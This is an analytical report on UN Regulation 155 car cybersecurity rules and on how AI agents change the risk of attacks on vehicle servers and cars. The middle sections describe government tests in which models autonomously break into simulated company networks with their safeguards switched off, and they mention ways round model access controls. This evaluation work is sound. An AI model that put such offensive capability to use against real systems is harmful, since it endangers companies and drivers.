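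The most visible effect of Regulation 155 so far is that manufacturers have stopped selling some cars. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan from the EU market around the July 2024 deadline, and Volkswagen had already ended its small Up. Both companies cited the new cybersecurity rules, and Volkswagen said a new electronic architecture for the Up would have cost too much. The leeway for older types evidently did not make these models worth keeping, so the rules were more than a formality. But the withdrawals do not show that the cars were easy to attack or that their replacements are harder to attack, and the cars already sold remained on the road.

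Under the US restrictions, the government let Volvo keep selling cars but refused Polestar permission, according to a headline on InsideEVs. Both brands belong to the group around the Chinese carmaker Geely. The decisions show that the government enforces the rule, but not how secure either company's cars are.

Those who think Regulation 155 improves practice can point out that it requires carmakers selling in Europe to assess how a vehicle's parts might be attacked together, keep useful logs and make someone responsible for vulnerabilities after the sale. Carmakers could skip all of this before the regulation, but now they risk losing access to the market if they do. The risk assessment also has to cover how control units interact, which PlaxidityX thinks companies often fail to test.

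The opposing case is that an authority mainly certifies that a company has suitable processes, and such a company can still make serious mistakes. Terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "sufficient" leave a lot to judgement. The authority concentrates its tests on risks that the manufacturer rated high, so it may miss one that the manufacturer underestimated. A certificate lasts up to three years, but the software in the vehicles and on the servers may change every few weeks.

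The Volkswagen data leak supports this criticism. It came to light five months after the rules began to apply to all new vehicles in the EU, and Regulation 155's catalogue specifically lists accidental sharing of vehicle data from backend servers. The leak shows that a large manufacturer can meet the conditions for selling cars in Europe and still leave a basic weakness in its backend, though one leak cannot show how often certified companies fail.

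Most published intrusions into backends involved customers in North America or Australia, so they are less useful as a test of the regulation. European backends may be more secure, or researchers may simply have examined them less. Comparing the same manufacturer's systems in Europe and the United States would help distinguish these explanations, but no such study appears to be public.

Approval authorities know how many applications they have refused, what their sample tests found and what manufacturers report each year, but Regulation 155 does not require them to publish any of this. No authority is publicly known to have withdrawn a manufacturer's certificate. The earliest certificates have already come up for renewal, but outsiders cannot tell whether those manufacturers had become better at stopping attacks or only at documenting their procedures.

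## What AI can do in finding and using software flaws

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack partly by the time and expertise it would take. AI has cut both for many attacks on ordinary software and company networks, and the largest measured gains came in 2026. Most of the public evidence comes from simulated networks and from open-source software, the freely published code that many other programs depend on.

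### From chatbots to agents

Early language models could explain a type of flaw or guess where one might be, but they could not check. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It reads part of a program, looks for a possible mistake, runs a test on a copy of the program, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Most ideas fail, but a failed test takes little effort, and the agent can carry on for hours. When a test makes the program misbehave, a human reviewer can repeat it.

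Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that open-source maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. CyberGym uses flaws that people had already found, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model can find new ones.

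The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks these abilities increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that improves a programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking without intending to.

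### Simulated company networks

Breaking into a company usually takes a long series of steps across many computers, and one mistake can end the attempt. The AI Security Institute therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

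Other models soon followed. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system on which the earlier version had failed.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
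| Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The December result is much clearer.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The earlier company network was weakly defended and contained a deliberate way through. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra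 solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders did not know about.

Two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, without human help. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models also carried out original security research and built their own tools instead of only applying known methods, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

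Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can do this reliably under the test's conditions. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty. Constantin dates the tests to 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of that length would not fit between those dates one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. An attacker with the same model could also work on several networks at once, which would require more money but no additional skilled staff.

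### What made the test easier

The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two other conditions that favoured the models. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after first getting into the company's network.

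Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about moving through a hardened network and weaker evidence about breaking into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, though, the error does not explain the gap between models.

The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer possible ways in. The models had no internet access, and the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The five months of work on the range went into building it, so they are not a fair comparison for the five-hour attack, though some coverage used them that way. No one has published how long a person takes to complete Zero Energy, so we don't know how much faster the models were than an expert.

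The result supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Zero Energy is directly relevant to the second criterion.

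Tests by the security company Irregular bear more on the first, because its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 per cent at each level for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. The Elite results are still informative, because in November a model that had failed the hardest tasks on real products could get a perfect score on a simulated network.

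### Flaws in widely used software

Anthropic publishes the most detailed record of what AI has found outside such tests. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models and also scans open-source projects itself. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings in its disclosure dashboard. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, counted before anyone checks it.

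Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629. It had sent more than 3,200 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

The 94 per cent is a good sign that the models' findings are usually real, but it may not hold for all 37,966, because the firms gave priority to findings that looked serious rather than reviewing a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. The models have also tended to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 findings that the model rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 1,094,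 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

Finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. The share fixed has since doubled to about 12 per cent, but the number reported and not yet fixed has tripled to about 4,460. The outside firms have also confirmed more than 4,000 findings that they have not passed on, though some are duplicates or were already known. Anthropic keeps the details private, but another model of similar ability could probably find many of the same flaws, so the unfixed ones are a growing risk.

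VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have used. It found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Maintainers know best how people use their software, and this rejection rate is much higher than the outside firms', but it comes from a single project.

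Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checks these claims against Anthropic's figures and finds that some of the criticism is justified and some is based on a misreading. The public record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have found with the same models and fixed in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore probably higher than either count, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

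Repairs go faster where one organisation controls the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) refers to problems in Anthropic's own systems, although an "issue" may be much smaller than a reported vulnerability. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and fixed a previously unknown one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Volunteers who maintain open-source software in their spare time cannot work at that pace, and once they publish a fix, every company that uses the software still has to install it.

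### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI described the flaws as among the most serious security issues in recent memory and said that AI had found them before attackers did.

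Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers already knew about at least one of the flaws. According to Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. Part of the models' contribution was therefore probably to show how dangerous a neglected bug could be. Large software projects have long lists of known bugs that nobody considers urgent, and an attacker could use a capable model to look for dangerous ones.

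Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website operators. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Popular AI notes that these restrictions were precautions, not evidence of a break-in. The defenders' response caused much of the visible disruption, as it did when Intoxalock paused its systems.

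Accounts of the attacks differ. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports "mass activity" soon after them. However, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation in general rise with the number of flaws being found. Both can be right if most of the PHP activity consisted of searches for vulnerable servers and failed attempts. *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (Information Age, 2026) also describes active attacks, and Ferreira's headline describes the exploit as ravaging servers, but there appears to be no reliable public count of the servers that attackers took over.

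Six weeks after the fixes, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or "mass hysteria". The outcome was milder than people had feared, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the rapid repairs worked. The public evidence doesn't show which. Some risk remains because many servers run outdated versions of PHP and some intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

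### How attackers use AI

Through the summer and autumn, British officials saw far more software fixes than attacks. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Attacks had still not risen to match by early November, when the head of the National Cyber Security Centre said that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in most servers.

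Three weeks later this had begun to change. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses was new. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. So far AI seems mainly to have let them exploit known weaknesses faster and in more places.

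Even the strongest models often use simple methods to get into systems. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An organisation's ordinary mistakes may therefore matter more than a model's ability to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

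In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change what attackers want. If this is right, attackers will use most of the new capacity for theft, extortion and spying.

### Active defence and unfamiliar hardware

The largest gap in the published tests is the absence of active defenders. On a real network, a noisy attack sets off alarms, and staff can disconnect a computer or cancel an account while the intruder is still working. A model that tries hundreds of approaches may succeed easily in a test range but be caught within minutes at a company that watches its systems closely, though it might also learn to work quietly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests need active defenders for this reason. RAND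 also saw one model use the progress a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. A system only partly cleaned up after an intrusion could therefore be easier to attack the next time.

In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the vendor Alias Robotics reports testing attackers against an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the setup. The company uses these figures to promote its own software, and they do not show how the Astra models would have done. The range is also too wide to support a general estimate, but the results suggest that an active defender can greatly reduce attackers' success.

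Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's mistake can shut down a service that customers need, so a company will often want a person to approve each drastic step, which takes time.

AI agents have been tested less thoroughly on hardware than on software. An agent that looks for flaws in an open-source program can read all the code and run as many copies as its computing resources allow. With an unfamiliar device, it may have no source code, little documentation and only one expensive unit, which a failed test might damage. Results from the industrial range are easy to misread. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. The later successes came in a simulation. Irregular's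 suite includes real hardware, and its results give some reason to expect progress there, but the headline scores do not separate hardware results from software results.

### Who can use the strongest models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested. Only approved security users in its Daybreak programme can use a version that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI monitors how they use it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has combined its access programmes into three tiers. These controls make it harder for ordinary criminals to use the best models for an attack, but they depend on the company knowing who its customers are and on nobody getting around the safeguards. Criminals can already buy access to some commercial models through the illegal resellers that the NCSC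 mentions.

The restrictions also become less effective over time as other developers catch up. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that these models trailed the best ones in cyber ability by six to ten months, and that the gap later narrowed. If that older gap still held, an open-weight model could match the April version of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between May and September 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because the institute cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

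Defenders with early access can use the delay to fix the flaws that the restricted models find. Anthropic plans to shorten the time it keeps serious flaws private to 30 days, starting in January 2027. Researchers have commonly allowed about 90 days. A shorter period makes sense if someone else's model may soon find the same flaw, but it gives maintainers less time to fix it, and they have so far fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

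## How far AI changes the risk to vehicle fleets

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in ordinary software and to move through office networks. The evidence about vehicles is thinner, consisting of a few small studies, some industry warnings, and the record of how long past repairs took. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI makes break-ins at vehicle servers more likely, but its effect on the risk of attacks on moving cars is much less certain.

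### Studies of AI on vehicle software

*CyberLLM* (2026) reports the most direct test so far, of a system of AI agents that find and repair flaws in vehicle software. The test used nine control-unit programs written for the purpose, which contained 47 planted flaws, as well as clean programs. Fixed rules, which need no AI, found 34 per cent of the flaws (about 16). When a language model checked and extended the results, the system found about 70 per cent (about 33) and raised no false alarms on the clean programs.

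With the model, the system caught roughly twice as many flaws as the automatic rules did alone, but it still missed about 14. Real control units run larger programs from several suppliers, and their flaws are accidental, so the 70 per cent rate may not hold for them. The system also worked from source code, which an outsider normally doesn't have. The researchers have not yet tried it on realistic vehicle test benches.

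Outsiders usually have only the compiled firmware, which is much harder for people to read than source code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* that AI agents perform poorly on large firmware because it is compiled and combines many different parts that depend on one another. Their system, FirmHive, lets an agent pass parts of the job to further agents. On real firmware from public collections, it inspected about 2.3 times as many files as earlier agent systems and raised about 5.6 times as many alerts. Some alerts may be false, so the gain in real flaws found could be smaller.

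*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports on AI agents that searched for flaws in small but real firmware for embedded devices. The agents were less effective without specialist tools for reading compiled code, because they could not process enough of the code at once. At least one flaw they reported was a false alarm. One agent asked the researchers to buy devices to confirm what it had found, and the researchers concluded that people are still needed for this kind of check.

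Neither firmware study was specifically about cars, where confirming a flaw is even harder. Testing a control unit on a bench can confirm a flaw in that unit, but finding out whether the gateway and the other units would block an attack requires a whole vehicle.

Engineers can also use language models to write security tests for control units, as *STAF* (2025) describes. For example, a test can check that a unit rejects a badly formed message without crashing. This use of models mainly helps people who already have physical access to the unit.

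No agent in these studies worked on a complete car or tried to get from a manufacturer's servers to a driving function. There appears to be no vehicle equivalent of Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into in every completed run.

Hacking contests give a rough baseline. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) records that contestants earned $516,500 for 37 zero-days on the first day, or about $14,000 per flaw. The contest took place in January, three months before Anthropic began giving outside companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team at the general Pwn2Own contest in Berlin used language models in some part of its work, but it is unclear how many of the flaws the teams would have found without them. A sharp rise in the number of flaws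 found at the next automotive contest, under similar rules, would be some of the first evidence of AI's effect on vehicle equipment.

### What carmakers and analysts have said

The Japanese carmakers gave their warning at a press conference on 17 September 2026, according to AutoPro's *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026), though much of the coverage appeared in October. The press conference was about automated driving. Delorme reports that AI and hacking came up when a journalist asked how the American debate over restricting or encouraging AI would affect the industry's plans. Keiji Yamamoto of Toyota said the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) was discussing how to defend against attacks that use AI and how to design vehicles that resist hacking. Neither AutoPro nor Delorme mentions an incident or a test behind the warning.

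In October, JAMA's chairman, Koji Sato, held a public discussion with the head of Japan's electronics industry association at an event near Tokyo (JAMA, *Japan Mobility Show Bizweek 2026未来モビリティ会議で活発な議論 両会長対談も*, 2026). BigGo ファイナンス's *サイバー攻撃を新産業創出の阻害要因にするな、JEITA・自工会会長が共同表明* (2026) reports that both men considered stronger defences against cyberattacks essential but did not want the risk to hold back new industries. As reported, their statement was about cyberattacks in general.

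Yamamoto's concern about keeping code secret fits the technical evidence, since agents do better with source code than with firmware. But Delorme notes that a Quebec ethics commission found that locked software already limits independent repairs. Secrecy can also keep out well-meaning researchers, like the outsiders who found the flaws at Kia, Subaru and Spireon.

Financial analysts worry more about attacks on car companies than about attacks on cars. WardsAuto (2026) quotes Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's Analytics, who says that AI gives attackers tools to use against the industry's many small suppliers, some of which can't afford advanced security. Eric Greaser of Moody's Ratings expects automated searches for missing patches and configuration mistakes to outpace repairs. Among the sectors that Moody's rates, the car industry had the largest share of companies with a recent cyber incident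 as of December 2025. These are reasons to expect more break-ins at car companies, but they provide little evidence about whether an intruder could affect driving.

### No known AI attack on vehicles

No attackers are publicly known to have used AI against vehicles. The nearest recent case is a series of extortion attacks in mid-2025. According to WardsAuto, attackers got into remote command systems through a companion app, took control of door locks and ignition, and demanded money from the owners they had locked out. The article does not name the manufacturer, give the number of cars involved or mention AI. The case shows that criminals can make money from remote commands, which gives them a reason to look for similar flaws but not to hurt anyone, since extortion depends on owners who can pay.

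The security company Upstream counted about a fifth more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, and the number of ransom-related incidents doubled. WardsAuto's article on Upstream's report says instead that attacks more than doubled, and it also links a sharp rise in attacks to the industry's early adoption of AI. The figures do not show that AI caused either increase.

Attackers used zero-days in business software in 2025, reportedly including one in an attack on a British carmaker. Maimon (2026), in *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities*, finds the number of such flaws suspicious but acknowledges there is no public evidence that AI produced them. Maimon is a vice-president at Upstream, which would gain from a link between AI and these flaws.

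The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers are not using AI against vehicles. A command looks the same in a server's logs whether a person or a model chose it. The record is also short, because the most capable models have existed for only about eight months. If AI-assisted attacks on fleets happened at random about once a year, there would be a 51 per cent chance of seeing none in eight months.

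### Likelihood when expertise is cheap

Breaking into the servers never required much scarce expertise. Sam Curry and his friends worked part-time with ordinary web-testing skills. Before Eaton Zveare broke into a dealer portal in 2025, he had found flaws in the online platforms of several other manufacturers, including Honda and Toyota, according to SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker’s Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft*. In 2026 two brands were still using the original password on a login server.

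The number of break-ins probably depended more on how many people were looking for flaws and how long they kept at it. AI agents can do a lot more of this searching at low cost. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost GPT-6.2 Astra's testers about $168, and an attacker could start many runs at once. Vehicle backends consist largely of the same kinds of web services, identity software and staff tools as other companies' systems, so AI will very likely make break-ins there more frequent. The size of the increase is unknown because no one has published a test of current models against a carmaker's backend with its defenders at work.

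Expertise mattered more for attacks on systems inside the vehicle. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek needed years of experience with other cars before they hacked the Jeep, and the Keen team spent many months on the Tesla. The flaws are often unremarkable, though. *From Bug Bounty to Battlefield*, by the security vendor VicOne, reports that the leading flaws at the 2025 automotive contest were long-known programming errors, which careful review and automated tests can prevent. Most of the experts' time probably went into understanding an unfamiliar system. AI could shorten this work considerably, although the firmware studies suggest that it helps less when the source code is missing.

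Even if AI makes expertise very easy to get, attackers still face other barriers. One is access to hardware for testing, which is a much bigger obstacle for a lone criminal than for a state that can buy whatever vehicles it wants.

Signing keys are a different kind of barrier, because a company protects them mainly by controlling where they are kept and who can use them. Finding a flaw in a program does not by itself give a model the key that signs the program's updates. Keys should continue to give good protection if they stay offline and several people must approve each release. A signing service permanently connected to the company's network is more exposed to AI, because its safety depends partly on that network's security, and the models' largest measured gains are in attacking networks.

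Differences between car models also slow attackers, as Miller and Valasek found with the Jeep. AI might help attackers understand each new design faster, but no public study has measured this.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to leave attackers' aims much as they are. Even if that is right, AI makes expertise easier to get, so more people could attempt an attack. Someone who wanted to kill strangers through their cars would once have needed a team of specialists, but might now need fewer of them or none.

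AI's effects on separate barriers can also multiply. If an attacker must get past two independent barriers and AI triples the chance of getting past each, the attack becomes nine times as likely to succeed. If AI helps with only one barrier, the attack becomes three times as likely to succeed. AI clearly helps attackers get past backend security, but it is unknown whether it helps as much with getting past the separation between remote commands and driving functions. The probability of success before AI is also unknown and may have been very low.

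### Scale

The number of vehicles an attacker can reach through a single breach depends mostly on how the company has built its servers. In 2022, before capable AI agents existed, Curry's group gained access to an estimated 15.5 million devices at Spireon. Sending one command to many vehicles takes only ordinary automation. So AI mainly raises the number of breaches, and a typical breach should reach about as many vehicles as before.

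AI could still increase the scale of an attack, for example by finding flaws in widely shared code. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* points out that embedded devices widely reuse the same open-source code for networking and for reading data, and open-source code is where AI has found the most flaws. Maimon cites the security company AISLE, which says its automated analyser found all 12 flaws that the OpenSSL project disclosed in January 2026. A great many products use OpenSSL, an encryption library, and one flaw in such a library can exist in several brands of car at once. What an intruder could do with the flaw would vary from car to car, and in many cars it may be useless to them.

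AI could also let one team study several car designs at the same time. So far, teams have mostly been unable to do this because each design takes months of expert work. That limit is one of the better reasons to doubt estimates in which millions of cars of different designs crash together, so a study showing that AI agents had removed it would be a serious warning.

Better attackers also weaken the protection that comes from having many separate systems, because simultaneous breaches become more likely. In the Georgia Tech model of Manhattan, stopping two large manufacturers' cars was much more likely to split the street network than stopping one manufacturer's. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of gaining enough control to stop any one manufacturer's cars, and that the manufacturers' systems are independent. The chance of stopping two particular manufacturers'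 cars is then 0.25 per cent. If AI raises the 5 per cent to 10, the chance for both rises to 1 per cent, a fourfold increase.

AI does not change what a driver can do with a hydraulic brake pedal in the first seconds of an attack. It could make more difference in attacks on driverless taxis, which have no driver to brake.

### Who finds flaws first, and how long repairs take

Defenders have some advantages. A carmaker has its own source code, test vehicles, engineers who know the design, and logs from the whole fleet. It can search a new program for flaws before any outsider sees it. *Mythos AI*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, says more generally that organisations in control of their own systems keep a "home-field" advantage.

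Carmakers have less of this advantage than most software companies because they often lack the source code for the parts they buy. Maimon warns that large open-source projects may get early help from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but suppliers' diagnostic tools and old components may not.

A carmaker that finds a flaw first still has to get the fix into the vehicles. There appears to be no public industry-wide figure for how long this takes, and individual cases vary enormously.

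| Flaw | Time until a fix was ready | How the fix reached vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Login servers of two brands, US (2026) | About two hours | On the servers, for all cars at once |
| Kia's dealer system (2024) | About two months | On the servers, for all cars at once |
| Tesla Model S gateway (2016) | Within ten days | Over the air |
| Jeep head unit (2015) | Nine months after the first warning | Recall, almost 99 per cent complete after two years |
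| KARR anti-theft unit (2026) | About 18 months | Owners install it through an app |

Several things slow down software fixes for vehicles. Maimon lists supplier-owned parts, officially approved software, regional variants and several generations of control units, in systems that may already have been in production for 10 to 15 years. A fix for a brake controller needs to be tested with every version of the other software it might run alongside. If it changes something the authorities approved, the maker may also need their agreement. Some control units can receive new software only at a workshop, and some old ones may never receive any.

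A simple calculation shows why these delays matter more when everybody searches faster. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* a year and the maker at a rate of *d*, both at random and independently. Once the maker has found the flaw, the repair takes *W* years to reach every vehicle. The maker finds it first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and the attackers then fail to find it during the repair with probability e^(−*aW*). The chance that they never learn of the flaw while any vehicle still has it is

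*P* = (*d*/(*a* + *d*)) × e^(−*aW*).

With invented rates of 0.1 for the attackers and 0.4 for the maker, *P* is 80 per cent if the repair takes two hours and 69 per cent if it takes 18 months. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, *P* stays at 80 per cent for the two-hour repair but falls to 18 per cent for the 18-month one. Shortening the 18-month repair to one month would raise *P* to 74 per cent.

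AI can therefore leave vehicles worse off even if it helps attackers and defenders equally, because it speeds up finding flaws much more than repairing them. Giving defenders the best models first would help. By the same formula, if only the maker becomes ten times as fast, *P* is 84 per cent even with an 18-month repair.

The formula leaves out several factors. Attackers who know about a flaw may be unable or unwilling to use it, and most vehicles get a fix well before the last one does. But releasing a fix can draw attackers' attention to a flaw that other vehicles still have.

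Speeding up repairs also carries risks. The faulty update that cut power to some moving Jeeps in 2025 was genuine software from the manufacturer, Stellantis. Nothing public suggests that Stellantis rushed it, but a company with only days to release a security fix has less time to catch such a fault. *CyberLLM* limits its agents for a similar reason. Each repair has to pass a fixed safety check, because a vehicle's safety requirements rule out letting an agent act without oversight.

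Vehicles can sometimes be protected before they are repaired. Sprint, for example, blocked the connection used in the Jeep attack, and a manufacturer can suspend a remote command on its servers until a fix is ready. These measures work against attacks that pass through systems the manufacturer or its mobile operator controls, which are the attacks that could reach a whole fleet at a distance.

### The case for alarm and the case for calm

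Security vendors make most of the case for alarm about vehicles. In May 2026 Maimon suggested that planners assume models about as good as Mythos Preview would become more widely available within 6 to 12 months, though he said this was not a forecast. Six months later, OpenAI had released a stronger model to the public, with safeguards that limit its help with hacking. Maimon also cites an analysis of 39 flaws published over ten days that spring, 18 of them in automotive and embedded software. Public catalogues record far more than 39 flaws in ten days, so the analysis covered only a selection and does not show that nearly half of all new flaws affect vehicles.

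In *What Lies Beyond Mythos*, published by VicOne, Seigo Yamamoto argues that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so carmakers should stop ranking repairs only by the severity of each flaw. This is plausible, since past attacks on cars also needed several flaws together. If he is right, companies that repair the highest-rated flaws first may leave a dangerous combination in place for years.

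Both companies sell protection against the danger they describe, but the Jeep and KARR cases independently show that repairs are slow. Organisations with less commercial interest also expect a difficult period. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* reports that experts advising the US government think AI will probably favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort an attack needs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, urges organisations that use business software to strengthen their defences, ideally within months. Neither publication is specifically about vehicles.

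Fewer of the sources that discuss AI and vehicles together argue that the risk is small. Carscoops considers stolen data and shut-down fleets more realistic threats than hijacked cars. The National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers' aims to stay much the same, which is consistent with that view. The National Academies' experts also think the advantage could shift to defenders later, given investment and collaboration. Published tests of AI don't contradict Carscoops, because no model has publicly gained control of the steering or brakes of a moving customer car.

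Present evidence justifies alarm about disruption. Attackers using abilities that AI models already have, against weaknesses that backends are known to contain, would cause more break-ins, extortion and immobilised vehicles. There is less reason for alarm about mass crashes, but that judgement depends on barriers inside the vehicle that hardly anyone has tested with current models. Those barriers are of most concern in connected cars that predate the cybersecurity rules, many of which will still be on the road when much stronger models are cheap.
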